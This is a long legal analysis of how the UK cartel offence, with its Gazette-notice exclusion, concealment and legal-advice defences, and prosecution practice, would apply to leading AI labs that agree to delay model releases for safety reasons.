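According to the government's notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the prosecution must prove that no exception in section 188A applies. These notes do not bind a court, and English courts sometimes make the accused prove that an exception applies. But the notes are probably right here, because section 188B expressly requires a defendant to "show" that a defence applies and section 188A has no similar wording.

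In most cases the prosecutor's task would be easy. If the agreement contains no promise to publish and no notice ever appeared, the defence would have little to argue. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is mixed. For example, a signed agreement might contain a publication clause that one executive later claims nobody meant to honour. The jury would have to acquit if it thought the clause might have been genuine.

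No business is publicly known to have used the Gazette route. Ashurst wrote in August 2018 that it was not aware of any such notice, and there seems to be no later public example. The Gazette lists cartel notices in its guide to notice types, but this shows only that it is prepared to publish one. When the government asked in 2013 how many notices were likely, no one could give an estimate.

Several things may explain the lack of use. Secret cartels won't advertise their agreements. Businesses with lawful agreements may not think section 188 applies to them, or may not want to suggest in print that it might. Ashurst thought companies might find it commercially preferable to rely on the defences. An AI lab that placed a notice could therefore be the first, and would have no precedent for the wording. The CMA did not rule out further guidance, but said it would depend on practical experience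 of the exclusions.

### Why Parliament added the exclusions

Viscount Younger, the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, explained the exclusions on 26 February 2013 (Parallel Parliament, *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate*, 2013). He said that a limited number of agreements might technically fit the offence while being lawful under the civil rules, and that people who made them should be able to avoid committing a crime by notifying those affected. He contrasted these agreements with hardcore cartels, which he said were "clandestine to a high degree", with secret meetings and code words.

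Under the original offence (*Part 6 Cartel offence*, 2003), bidding arrangements already did not count as bid-rigging if the person requesting bids would know about them by the time a bid was made. The 2013 reform extended that approach to arrangements on prices, supply, production and market-sharing.

Lord Whitty, speaking for the Labour opposition, welcomed the removal of the dishonesty requirement but thought the exclusions undermined the change. He argued that a cartel could harm consumers and small businesses whether or not its members had published it, and said the proposal reminded him of when the law protected registered cartels. He wanted to keep only the exclusion for legal requirements and to let courts treat openness as a reason for a lighter sentence. The government refused because people who had done nothing unlawful under the civil rules would then have faced conviction.

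Lord Whitty's objection is strong for a pact among leading AI labs. 2 Hare Court (2015), a set of barristers' chambers, describes the exclusions as broadly meant for cases where the harmful effects "have been negated or were never intended". A customer who learns that two builders have fixed their prices can go to a third, so disclosure may reduce the harm. But if every leading lab has joined a pact to delay releases, customers who learn about it from the Gazette still cannot buy the delayed models.

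The government answered that the CMA could still take civil action against a published agreement that damaged competition, and that the notice would help the CMA find it. On this view, the exclusions move the dispute from a criminal court to the civil regime, where the companies can try to justify the pact.

That suits a safety pact fairly well. Even Lord Whitty accepted that a restrictive practice might sometimes be sensible to meet "safety requirements", though he wanted the authorities to weigh the reasons in each case. Section 188A does not take the reasons into account. A proper notice would protect executives who delayed a dangerous model as well as those who delayed a harmless one to keep selling the old version at full price.

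## What defences are left if the pact was open but never formally published?

An executive can still be acquitted if the labs neither advertised the pact in a Gazette nor agreed to disclose it to customers. Section 188B contains three defences, and proving any one is enough. Two require that the executive did not intend to conceal the pact, and the third that he or she took steps to get legal advice before agreeing to it. Someone who announced the pact openly or consulted lawyers first has a good chance of proving one. A credible defence may also stop a case before trial, because the CMA has to consider likely defences when it judges the prospects of conviction. A proper Gazette notice is still more secure than a defence, because it means there was no offence.

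### What the accused has to prove

The table follows *Defences to commission of cartel offence*, the official text of section 188B.

| Defence | What the accused must show | Relevant time | Which pacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer defence, section 188B(1) | He or she did not intend to conceal the nature of the arrangements from customers at all times before they agreed to buy | When the parties made the agreement | Only those that would affect supply in the UK |
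| CMA defence, section 188B(2) | He or she did not intend to conceal the nature of the arrangements from the CMA | When the parties made the agreement | Any |
| Legal-advice defence, section 188B(3) | He or she took reasonable steps to ensure that professional legal advisers would learn the nature of the arrangements, in order to get advice about them | Before the parties made the agreement | Any |

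Because the accused must prove a defence on the balance of probabilities, jurors who find the evidence on it evenly balanced must reject it.

Each executive needs his or her own defence under section 188B, because that section depends on what "he or she" intended or did, whereas the exclusions depend on what the parties agreed. Two people on the same call could therefore get different verdicts if one had already drafted a press release and the other had told a colleague to keep the deal quiet.

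The concealment defences are less demanding than the exclusions. They concern only the "nature" of the arrangements, so the executive does not have to show that anyone published a list of companies and products. Nobody needs to have received the information either. The defences depend on what the executive intended on the day of the agreement. An executive who meant to hide the pact that day has neither concealment defence, even after later confessing everything.

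Not telling the CMA about a pact is different from concealing it. The CMA says in its guidance that the CMA defence does not require anyone to notify it of a pact, and that it has no duty to respond if someone does. It will consider any evidence that an individual tried to bring the pact to its attention. It can still take civil action against a pact it has been told about, immediately or years later.

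The difficulty is proving that there was no intent to conceal the pact. When the CMA consulted on the guidance, one suggestion was that a defendant would in practice need positive evidence of a plan to tell customers or the regulator. Two respondents pointed out that businesses often keep agreements confidential for legitimate reasons. The CMA declined to give examples of what would count as concealment, because it did not want its guidance to replace the words of the Act. Whelan thinks ordinary commercial confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether a defendant's silence was innocent. Executives who have publicly announced their pact are in a much better position on this point than most defendants.

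### A pact announced on stage, with confidential thresholds

Suppose three chief executives tell a conference that they have agreed with one another not to release models above a certain capability threshold until stated safeguards are ready. They keep the threshold confidential because it refers to dangerous abilities, and nobody publishes a notice in the Gazette.

Both concealment defences are available and strong. The audience has learned which companies are involved and that they have agreed to hold back products. That is the nature of the pact, and the exact threshold is a detail. The companies have not concealed anything from a customer who missed the news.

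The announcement is only evidence of what the executives intended when they agreed. A prosecutor might suggest that they had planned to stay silent and went public because a journalist had found out. A dated plan for the announcement would rebut that suggestion.

The confidential threshold could still cause trouble if the executives described it misleadingly. They might say the pact covers "extremely dangerous future systems" when the threshold in fact blocks every model they had planned to launch that year. A jury could well decide that they meant to conceal the pact's nature from customers. They would be wise to send the CMA the full terms in confidence. If they had planned to do that when they made the agreement, they would have the CMA defence even if their speeches had misled customers.

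### A private call, with an announcement planned for later

Suppose the same executives make the agreement on a private call on 1 March and intend to announce it on 22 March. Investigators find out about it on 10 March.

MacCulloch believes the concealment defences exist for the gap between making an arrangement and disclosing it, and expects them to weaken as the gap gets longer. Their wording is broader, since it does not require the parties to have intended a Gazette notice or any other formal disclosure. But the point about time is sensible, because taking three weeks to prepare an announcement is much easier to explain than taking eight months.

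The customer defence suits this case fairly well because of the words "at all times". An executive loses the defence by intending to hide the pact from customers for the whole time before they agree to buy, so secrecy that ends earlier does not defeat it. Customers for the withheld model cannot buy it until long after 22 March. The defence is weaker in relation to people who take out ordinary subscriptions between 1 and 22 March. The executives knew that those customers would sign up without hearing of the pact, which matters if it affects the value of what they are buying.

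The words "at all times" do not appear in the CMA defence. A prosecutor could argue that an executive who meant to keep the pact from the CMA for three weeks did intend to conceal it. The executive would reply that waiting to announce something is not concealing it, and that the CMA would learn of the pact on 22 March along with everyone else. The executive probably has the better argument, particularly if MacCulloch is right about the purpose of the section, but the difference in wording gives the prosecutor some support.

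Much would depend on the evidence of a real plan to announce the pact. A booked venue, a draft statement and an email asking the press office to keep the date free would help. An understanding that the labs would go public "when the time is right" would help very little. An intention to announce the pact only if it worked would be worse, because it implies that they would have concealed the pact if it failed. An executive who left the announcement to the others might have no documents of his own to show the jury.

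### Company lawyers review the draft

In the third case, the labs' own lawyers read a draft of the pact before anyone agrees to it, but the labs never announce it. The executives may have no concealment defence, but the legal-advice defence could still protect them.

According to the CMA, "professional legal advisers" include both in-house and outside lawyers who qualified in the UK. It thinks the term "could also apply" to foreign lawyers with an equivalent qualification, which matters to AI companies whose legal departments are mostly in California. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *UK flexes its criminal enforcement muscle* (2014) criticised the draft guidance for not explaining what "equivalent" meant or how much the lawyer had to be told, and the final version doesn't explain either. An American attorney would probably count, but a prosecutor might still ask whether it was reasonable to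 consult only American lawyers about a pact that would restrict sales in Britain.

The executive must take these steps before making the agreement. If the chief executives settled the pact in December, first asking for a legal review in January is too late. The advice can arrive after the agreement, because section 188B(3) covers advice sought before the parties implement the arrangements as well as before they make them. An executive who sent the draft to the general counsel at nine and agreed to the pact at ten, before anyone had read the draft, might therefore still have a defence.

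The executive must also have taken the steps personally. A chief executive who instructed the lawyers plainly did. A chief scientist who joined the call and assumed that somebody in legal had approved the plan may not have taken any step that counts. If the scientist had asked "has legal seen this?" and got a clear yes, that might be enough.

The lawyers need to know what the pact really is. If the draft describes a common testing standard but omits an understanding that nobody will launch before Christmas, the executive has not taken reasonable steps to disclose the pact's nature. The CMA also expects the disclosure to be a genuine attempt to get advice about the arrangement, so copying a lawyer into an email to forty people would be poor evidence.

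Section 188B(3) does not require the advice to be favourable or the executive to follow it. Respondents to the consultation asked the CMA to confirm that the defence depended on seeking advice, whatever the lawyers said. The CMA replied only that the attempt to get advice must be genuine and that each case would depend on its facts. *The Brave New World of UK Competition Law*, by the law firm CMS, says more directly that the defence may apply even if the client does not follow the advice.

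An executive who personally sent lawyers a full and accurate draft before agreeing therefore has the most secure defence in these four cases, at least on the present wording. A dated email is much easier to prove than the absence of an intention to conceal. One practical risk is legal professional privilege, the rule that lets clients keep their lawyers' advice secret. Privilege in advice to a company normally belongs to the company, so a chief executive who has since left might need those emails at trial and find that the old employer refuses to release them. The CMA acknowledged that privilege was likely to cause problems but left it to defendants to decide how to establish the defence.

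### Briefing the AI Security Institute but not the CMA

The labs might instead describe their pact in detail to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, without contacting the CMA or telling the public.

The customer defence would probably fail. Customers learned nothing from the briefing, and if the labs meant to keep the pact between themselves and the institute, they intended customers to buy without knowing about it.

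The CMA defence is possible but uncertain. Briefing the institute does not count as telling the CMA, even though both are part of government. The briefing is still helpful evidence, because people who want to hide a cartel from the authorities seldom describe it to civil servants. It would help more if the labs had invited the institute to share their slides with other departments. If they had asked it to keep the slides from the CMA, the defence would be close to hopeless.

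Most executives would fall between those extremes and would say that they never thought about the CMA. On a literal reading, that is a complete defence, because nobody can intend to conceal something from a body they never thought about. But a jury might not believe it. Amodei and Altman have both discussed the competition-law problem in public, so the head of a leading AI lab would struggle to claim that they had not thought of the competition regulator.

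This is the least secure of the four positions unless the executives also consulted lawyers. It is also the easiest to improve, since they could send the CMA the same slides on the day they agree. Doing so would increase the risk of a civil investigation into their companies.

### Are the defences too generous?

The three defences were late additions to the 2013 reform, and the public consultation had not covered them. Stephan (2013), a competition law academic at the University of East Anglia, believes the government added them to placate business. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' group, had warned that the reformed offence might criminalise many ordinary commercial deals, and said that business considered the protection for open agreements unworkable.

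The government explained in the Lords that prior disclosure is sometimes impractical (Hansard, 2013). Viscount Younger mentioned insurers who jointly underwrite certain contracts, which their customers know is common, and information already available in a suitable forum, such as technical standards. The second example is quite close to an AI safety standard that the labs have published themselves but never advertised in a Gazette.

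Lord Whitty wanted all three defences to count only towards a lighter sentence, and he thought the legal-advice defence extraordinary. He argued that a cartel could hurt consumers "whether or not my learned friend has been informed", meaning the lawyer. He said he found the minister's reply very difficult to understand, but he withdrew his amendments.

Academic critics have mostly not challenged the concealment defences. Whelan expects them to have little effect in practice and sees some merit in them, because a person who did not intend to conceal a cartel did not intend to mislead anyone. That justification fits the customer defence better than the CMA defence, which is available to an executive who deceives every customer but is frank with the regulator.

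The legal-advice defence has had a much worse reception. Within weeks of the Act's passage, Whelan warned in a post for the Centre for Competition Policy (2013) that cartel members could protect themselves by telling a lawyer about their plans, and that the lawyer would face professional discipline for reporting them. MacCulloch writes that the defence "beggars belief", and wonders whether posting a letter to a foreign lawyer without a return address would be enough. He objects more fundamentally that legal advice has no bearing on how blameworthy someone is, and that an executive who believes an agreement is legitimate can publish it.

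Abuse of the defence has practical limits. Stephan points out that the companies would still face fines and claims for damages. An employee running a cartel behind the company's back would have to know about the defence in advance and find an independent lawyer, since the company's own lawyers owe their duty to the company. These obstacles would hardly hinder the chief executive of an AI lab, who can send a draft to the general counsel without arousing suspicion.

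Stephan proposes that judges read a further condition into the defence, requiring the accused to have taken reasonable steps to act on the advice. A burglar cannot escape conviction by consulting a solicitor beforehand, and Stephan doubts that Parliament meant to treat cartels differently. The minister had contrasted legitimate business with "clandestine" conduct, and it is hard to describe ignoring a lawyer's warning as legitimate. Stephan developed the argument in *The UK Cartel Offence* (2014), calling the literal reading an absurdity that defeats the purpose of the legislation.

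Whelan agrees that the result is absurd but doubts that judges can fix it. Their power to add words to a statute is very limited, and he found nothing in the parliamentary record to show that Parliament wanted the extra condition. He also considered requiring lawyers to report planned cartels to the authorities, but rejected this because it would intrude too much on legal privilege and would be easy to avoid by using a lawyer abroad. He and MacCulloch both want Parliament to repeal the defence.

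Whelan is probably right about the courts. Adding a condition to a defence makes more people guilty, and judges are reluctant to do that to a defendant who relied on the words as Parliament wrote them. But the risk that they would add one is large enough that an AI executive should take it into account. Lawyers asked about a release-delay pact would probably warn of a serious risk that it is criminal and recommend a Gazette notice. An executive who then signed without arranging one would have a defence on the literal reading but could lose it on Stephan's.

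No court appears to have chosen between the two readings or interpreted any other part of section 188B. Whelan reported in 2015 that the CMA had not yet charged anyone under the amended offence, and MacCulloch, writing about five years later, was still waiting for a case to test it. The water tank trial, which was still the only contested one when Stephan wrote *The Cartel Trial*, fell under the old law. An executive who relied on section 188B over an AI pact might therefore have to argue its meaning without precedent, possibly as far as the Court of Appeal.

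## Does a government request, order or antitrust waiver protect executives?

Government backing prevents an offence only if it is a legal requirement with force in the UK. Executives do not commit the cartel offence by making an agreement that British legislation requires, but a minister's request, a summit pledge, an American executive order or an American antitrust exemption does not protect them. As of early December 2026, no UK law appears to require AI companies to limit development or delay releases, so this exclusion is of little use yet.

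### What counts as a legal requirement

Under section 188A(3), in *Circumstances in which cartel offence not committed*, there is no offence "if the agreement is made in order to comply with a legal requirement". This exclusion does not require the parties to publish anything or tell their customers, so labs could rely on it even for an agreement that the government had ordered them to keep secret.

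The definition of "legal requirement" comes from paragraph 5 of Schedule 3 to the Competition Act 1998. It covers requirements "imposed by or under any enactment in force in the United Kingdom". It also covers requirements under the EU withdrawal agreement, or the parallel agreement with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if they have legal effect in the UK without further legislation.

Before Brexit, the definition also included requirements under the EU treaties, and under the law of another member state if that law had legal effect in the UK. Both were removed on 31 December 2020. The remaining European part matters mainly in Northern Ireland, where some EU rules on goods still apply. An EU rule that bound a lab only in Paris or Dublin would not count.

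The words "by or under" cover statutes as well as regulations, licence conditions and binding directions issued under statutory powers. The enactment must be in force, so labs that agreed to pause because of a bill still before Parliament could not rely on the exclusion, even if the bill became law a month later.

The agreement must also be made "in order to comply", and most safety rules bind each company separately. Suppose regulations banned the release of any model above a threshold until a regulator had approved it. Each lab could obey without speaking to its rivals, so if three labs agreed to wait for approval, it is doubtful that they did so in order to comply. They probably wouldn't need the exclusion, because an agreement to obey an existing ban leaves supply no lower than it would otherwise be. The exclusion matters more if the law requires rivals to act together, for example to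 draw up and follow a common release standard.

Labs might also agree to do more than the law requires. If regulations imposed a 30-day wait before each release and the labs agreed on 90 days, the civil exclusion in the *Competition Act 1998* would protect only part of the agreement, because it applies "to the extent to which" the agreement is made to comply with a legal requirement. Section 188A(3) omits those words, so a defence lawyer could argue that it protects the whole agreement. A court would probably reject that argument, because labs don't need to agree on 90 days to comply with a 30-day rule.

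### Requests, pledges and orders

| Source of backing | Is it a legal requirement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| UK statute or regulations that oblige labs to agree on a limit | Yes, once in force | An enactment imposes the duty |
| Binding direction or licence condition under a UK statute | Yes, but only for what it requires | Someone imposes the duty under an enactment |
| Minister's request | No | The labs are free to refuse |
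| Voluntary commitments at a summit | No | No enactment imposes them |
| US executive order | No | It is not a UK enactment |
| American antitrust exemption | No | It is not a UK enactment, and it permits coordination without requiring it |

A minister's request does not protect executives, which may seem harsh. Suppose that after a serious incident a minister asks the heads of three labs to hold back their next models until Christmas, and they agree with one another to do so. They have done what the government wanted, but no enactment obliged them to. The minister cannot authorise the agreement either, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents the government from suspending laws without Parliament's consent.

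A government request might still help executives in court. English judges can stop a prosecution as an abuse of process if the authorities had promised not to bring it. In *R v Croydon Justices, ex parte Dean* (1993), the High Court did this for a teenager after the police had assured him that he would not be prosecuted. An executive with a clear assurance from a minister could try the same argument, but a request to delay a model is not an assurance about prosecution.

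Executives would be much safer if the minister asked each lab separately and each decided alone, because there would then be no agreement between the labs. Similarly, if a foreign government, such as the US, ordered several labs to stop a training run and each obeyed, their executives would not have made an agreement. They would run a risk only if they added a deal of their own, such as agreeing to continue the stop after the order expired.

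Voluntary commitments offer even weaker protection. On 29 September 2026 executives from companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that they pledged four layers of internal controls and independent audits, and that the accord leaves open the possibility that these commitments will become law. Controls and audits do not in themselves limit output, so on that description the signatories do not need an exclusion. If they later agreed to limit releases, the prospect of American legislation would not protect them in Britain.

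### The American dispute over an exemption

Amodei had written that some coordination would need government support, and AI companies then sought it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions so that they could agree on limits.

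Other officials and politicians were more open to cooperation. One senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

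The case for an exemption is that an explicit agreement to slow down is legally dangerous in America whatever its motive, and that companies afraid of being sued will avoid even useful cooperation. The consumer lawsuit reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) gives them some reason to be afraid, since the companies it names had announced no pact.

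Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) nevertheless opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the leading developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulation in advance instead. Others worried that technology would soon make a rule written by Congress obsolete. Many did want guidance from the antitrust agencies, possibly through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

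Critics outside that group were blunter. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objected that the companies wanted immunity from collusion law as well as a special regulator and the power to override state laws. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, of the law firm V&E, takes the milder view that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

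Miller's point is persuasive for shared testing but less so for an agreed delay. As one of the Chamber's experts noted, if existing law is to permit restraints that safety requires, agencies and courts will have to weigh safety against lost competition, which the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably forbids. The society had banned competitive bidding among its members on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Court ruled against it. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. But guidance would not stop consumers from suing, so labs that wanted to agree a delay would have good reason to ask for more than guidance.

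The argument that existing law can cope would be even weaker under section 188, which does not weigh benefits. But the Gazette route makes a special exemption from the crime less necessary in Britain, though the companies might still want one from the civil ban. Ministers can add exclusions by order under section 3 of the *Competition Act 1998*, but only "with respect to the Chapter I prohibition". Section 188A takes only the definition of a legal requirement from that Act, so the text suggests that such an order would not remove criminal liability.

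### Why an American waiver would not bind a UK prosecutor

If Congress changed course and passed an exemption that expressly covered the release-delay pact, the exemption could protect the labs from American prosecutors and from lawsuits like the one the consumers brought. It would not protect them in Britain, where prosecutors apply UK legislation, which Congress cannot amend.

The exemption would also fail the test in section 188A(3) because it would permit coordination without requiring it. Even a British statute that only allowed AI companies to discuss limits would fall outside the subsection. Parliament would have to make the agreement compulsory or state that section 188 did not apply.

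A waiver would help executives in America resist extradition, and the CMA could consider it when deciding whether to prosecute. But it could also increase the risk in the UK, because labs that had avoided a firm agreement for fear of American law might then sign one that covered British customers. Their lawyers would need to deal with section 188 separately.

### What UK ministers have proposed

At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage", and then to develop a global code. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said there that the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026)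 reported both speeches.

If Narayan were right, executives might try to present a training cap as an agreement to comply with copyright law. The argument would almost certainly fail, because copyright law does not require rivals to agree on how capable their models should be. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers can train on material that they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually face a civil claim.

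Narayan sounded more willing to legislate on 12 October, when he said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government published the speech as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). According to *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (Koopman, 2026), he wanted leading developers to do more to identify risks, report incidents and strengthen safeguards. A lab could do all of this without limiting its output or making a deal with a competitor.

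The closest proposal to a relevant legal requirement is a clause the government tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model, because that might make the developer a critical supplier.

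Once such a clause was in force, a binding order under it would count as a legal requirement, but it would protect only agreements made in order to comply with it. If a minister ordered three labs to run a joint test of how their models behaved in a power station's control system, an agreement on the test method would qualify. An agreement that none of them would release a model until all three had passed would go beyond the order, unless the order required that too. As Smith describes them, the powers concern inspection and testing, so they would give little protection to an agreement to delay releases and even less to one to cap training.

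*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten things that UK law lacks, including controls on training, safety evidence before release and a "power to stop". If the committee is right, no UK authority has a general power to issue the kind of order executives would need. The committee can recommend that Parliament fill these gaps, but it cannot make law.

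On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the UK government would seek common standards through the G20 before introducing its own AI legislation. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, maintained that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

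Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the cyber clause, unless he meant to rule out a general duty and keep a power to demand tests in particular cases. None of these plans would require labs to limit development or hold back releases. The international route would not do so by itself, because even a treaty does not change UK law until Parliament legislates. If the G20 leaders endorsed a cap on training in 2027 and the labs signed a pact to honour it before Parliament legislated, their executives would still have to rely on a Gazette notice or one of the other protections.

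## How likely is a prosecution?

A prosecution is very unlikely over a safety pact that AI companies had announced. British prosecutors have charged eleven people with the cartel offence since it came into force in 2003, none of them over an agreement made in public. They appear to have charged nobody under the version that has applied since April 2014. The CMA's guidance directs prosecutors towards people who hid what they were doing and whose conduct was plainly harmful. The risk would be noticeably higher for a secret pact or one that seemed designed to protect profits.

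### Who can bring a case

Outside Scotland, the CMA would almost certainly decide whether to prosecute, but the Serious Fraud Office can act without it, so executives could not assume they were safe because the CMA had decided not to prosecute. Anyone else needs the CMA's consent. English law generally allows private prosecutions, so without this rule a consumer group or a start-up that objected to a pact could prosecute the heads of the leading labs itself.

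Objectors could ask the High Court to review a refusal to prosecute, but judges rarely overturn one. In 2008 the House of Lords upheld the Serious Fraud Office's decision to drop an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia, even though Saudi threats to end counter-terrorism cooperation had prompted the decision.

In Scotland, a procurator fiscal, acting for the Lord Advocate, applies a separate code and weighs matters such as the seriousness of the offence, the time since it took place, victims' interests and general public concern. The CMA has no veto over prosecutions there, but it has a memorandum on cooperation with COPFS, the Scottish prosecution service. A delay to a worldwide release would affect customers in both Scotland and England, and the CMA says the agencies would discuss where to bring such a case. *Criminal enforcement of competition law* (O'Regan, 2017),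 a barrister's review of the offence, noted that every prosecution up to then had been in England.

### The two stages of the decision

The CMA first asks whether it has enough admissible, reliable and credible evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. It has to decide this separately for each suspect, taking account of the exclusions and any likely defence. If the evidence is sufficient, it then asks whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

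An announced pact is easy to prove from recordings of the executives describing it on stage, but those recordings also support the concealment defences. A secret pact would be harder to prove, but if prosecutors did prove it, the executives would have a weaker defence.

According to the CMA, a case that reaches the public-interest stage will usually go to prosecution unless the factors against prosecuting outweigh those in favour. One factor may outweigh several others. Prosecutors can also go ahead despite points in the suspect's favour and leave the judge to consider those points in sentencing. But the CMA can drop a case before it has collected all the evidence if the public interest clearly does not require a prosecution.

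### The public interest in prosecuting a release-delay pact

Suppose three leading labs have announced that they will hold back their next models until they can demonstrate certain safeguards, a step they expect to take six months.

**Obvious harm.** The CMA considers a cartel's effect on the market, customers' choices, prices and supply, as well as how long it lasted and how vulnerable the customers were. The pact would restrict supply, and if every leading lab had joined, customers would have no other leading lab to buy from. However, the pact's six months is short for a cartel.

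The CMA also says it will focus on cases where the harm is obvious "without the need for any detailed assessment". To judge this pact, prosecutors would need to know how dangerous the models were, whether the safeguards worked, and what would have happened without the delay. These questions are difficult and technical, and needing to ask them is a strong reason not to prosecute. The harm would be more obvious if the labs' own tests had shown that the models were safe.

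The pact also fits poorly with the CMA's description of hardcore cartels as lacking "countervailing customer benefits". Customers benefit if the delayed model is less likely to leak their data or follow an attacker's instructions. Preventing a large cyberattack would mostly benefit the public, so a strict prosecutor might not count it as a customer benefit.

**Profit motive.** This factor covers profits made by depriving customers of choices as well as by overcharging them. The executives would say they acted for safety, and investigators would check that claim against the executives' documents. A forecast that the delay would cost the lab £300 million would greatly help the executives. An email from the finance director welcoming another six months of sales from the old model would hurt their case, even if the safety concern was also real.

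**Concealment.** The CMA calls openness "an important factor", which strongly favours executives who announced their pact. They would lose much of this benefit if investigators found terms missing from the announcement, such as a promise not to cut prices during the delay.

**Seniority** counts against the people most likely to make a pact. The CMA asks whether a suspect was an instigator or ringleader and held a position of authority or trust, so the chief executive who proposed the delay would be an obvious suspect. A junior policy officer who followed instructions for a few weeks would be much less likely to face charges. Prosecutors would also check whether anyone had ignored the lab's competition-law policy or had tried to report the arrangement to senior management.

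The CMA considers whether an agreement harms public safety or innovation, but an AI pact could help or harm either. Holding back a model that can break into computer systems may protect hospitals from attack, but it may also deprive the hospitals' own engineers of the best tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do.

The effect on innovation depends partly on the terms. A delay holds back everyone who wanted to build on the new models. But if each lab can release as soon as its own safeguards pass, the labs have a reason to compete on safeguards. They mostly lose that incentive if they all have to wait for the slowest. Prosecutors would presumably want advice from the AI Security Institute, and it is hard to imagine them prosecuting if the institute thought the danger was serious and the delay sensible.

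The CMA must also consider whether a prosecution is proportionate to the likely outcome. A trial of AI executives would be long and expensive, and a judge might well pass a light sentence on people who had acted openly for safety reasons. The CMA could pursue the companies under the civil rules instead. The openness of the pact and the difficulty of showing obvious harm would probably outweigh the executives' seniority and the restriction on supply.

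### Every prosecution so far

When Parliament created the offence, the expectation was six to ten prosecutions a year. There have been four in 23 years, against eleven defendants.

| Case | Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marine hose | Peter Whittle, Bryan Allison and David Brammar | Pleaded guilty in June 2008; prison sentences, after an appeal, of 30, 24 and 20 months respectively |
| Airline fuel surcharges | Martin George, Andrew Crawley, Iain Burns and Alan Burnett, all current or former British Airways managers | Formally found not guilty in May 2010, after the prosecution offered no evidence |
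| Galvanised steel tanks | Nigel Snee | Pleaded guilty; six months in prison, suspended for 12 months, and 120 hours of community service (September 2015) |
| Galvanised steel tanks | Clive Dean and Nicholas Stringer | Acquitted by a jury in June 2015 |
| Precast concrete drainage | Barry Cooper | Pleaded guilty in March 2016; two years in prison, suspended for two years, with a six-month curfew and a seven-year ban from acting as a company director (2017) |

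**Marine hose.** Only the three marine hose defendants have gone to prison for the offence, and their convictions relied largely on the work of American prosecutors. Under the men's American plea deals, any prison time a British court imposed would reduce their American sentences. Kluwer Competition Law Blog described the British convictions as having "piggy-backed" on the American case. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the British authorities could build a case against a secret cartel and persuade a jury.

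The British Airways trial collapsed over the handling of evidence. According to O'Regan, more than 70,000 emails that the defence had never seen turned up in a key witness's account. A case against AI labs would involve far more material, because their staff discuss almost everything in writing. In its review of the failure, the Office of Fair Trading also pointed to the witnesses from Virgin Atlantic, the only other company in the alleged cartel, who had immunity but were as deeply implicated as the accused. A case that relied on one AI lab to give evidence against its only partner would have the same weakness.

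The **steel tanks** case is the most relevant to AI because it began with a safety standard. In June 2004 a certification body asked three rival manufacturers to form a working group on a new standard for the water tanks that supply fire sprinklers. The meetings continued, and the manufacturers began to discuss prices and customers. They secretly divided about 60 contractors between them on lists marked A, B and C, and told their sales staff to blame price rises on the cost of steel.

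The CMA had strong evidence, including a covert recording of a meeting in July 2012 and testimony from two participants. But one of those witnesses, Ian Dixon, agreed under cross-examination that the companies were "essentially saving lives by being in this agreement", because fierce competition had put the quality of the tanks at risk. The CMA replied that the existing standard guaranteed a certain quality. Stephan, who advised Dean's defence team and watched the proceedings, thought Dixon's answers were especially damaging to the prosecution.

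Prosecutors considering an AI case would notice how well the tank makers' safety argument was received. That argument was fairly weak, because the tank makers had raised their prices sharply and lied about why. Executives who had publicly delayed a dangerous model would have a much stronger one, though a judge should now tell the jury that good motives are not a defence.

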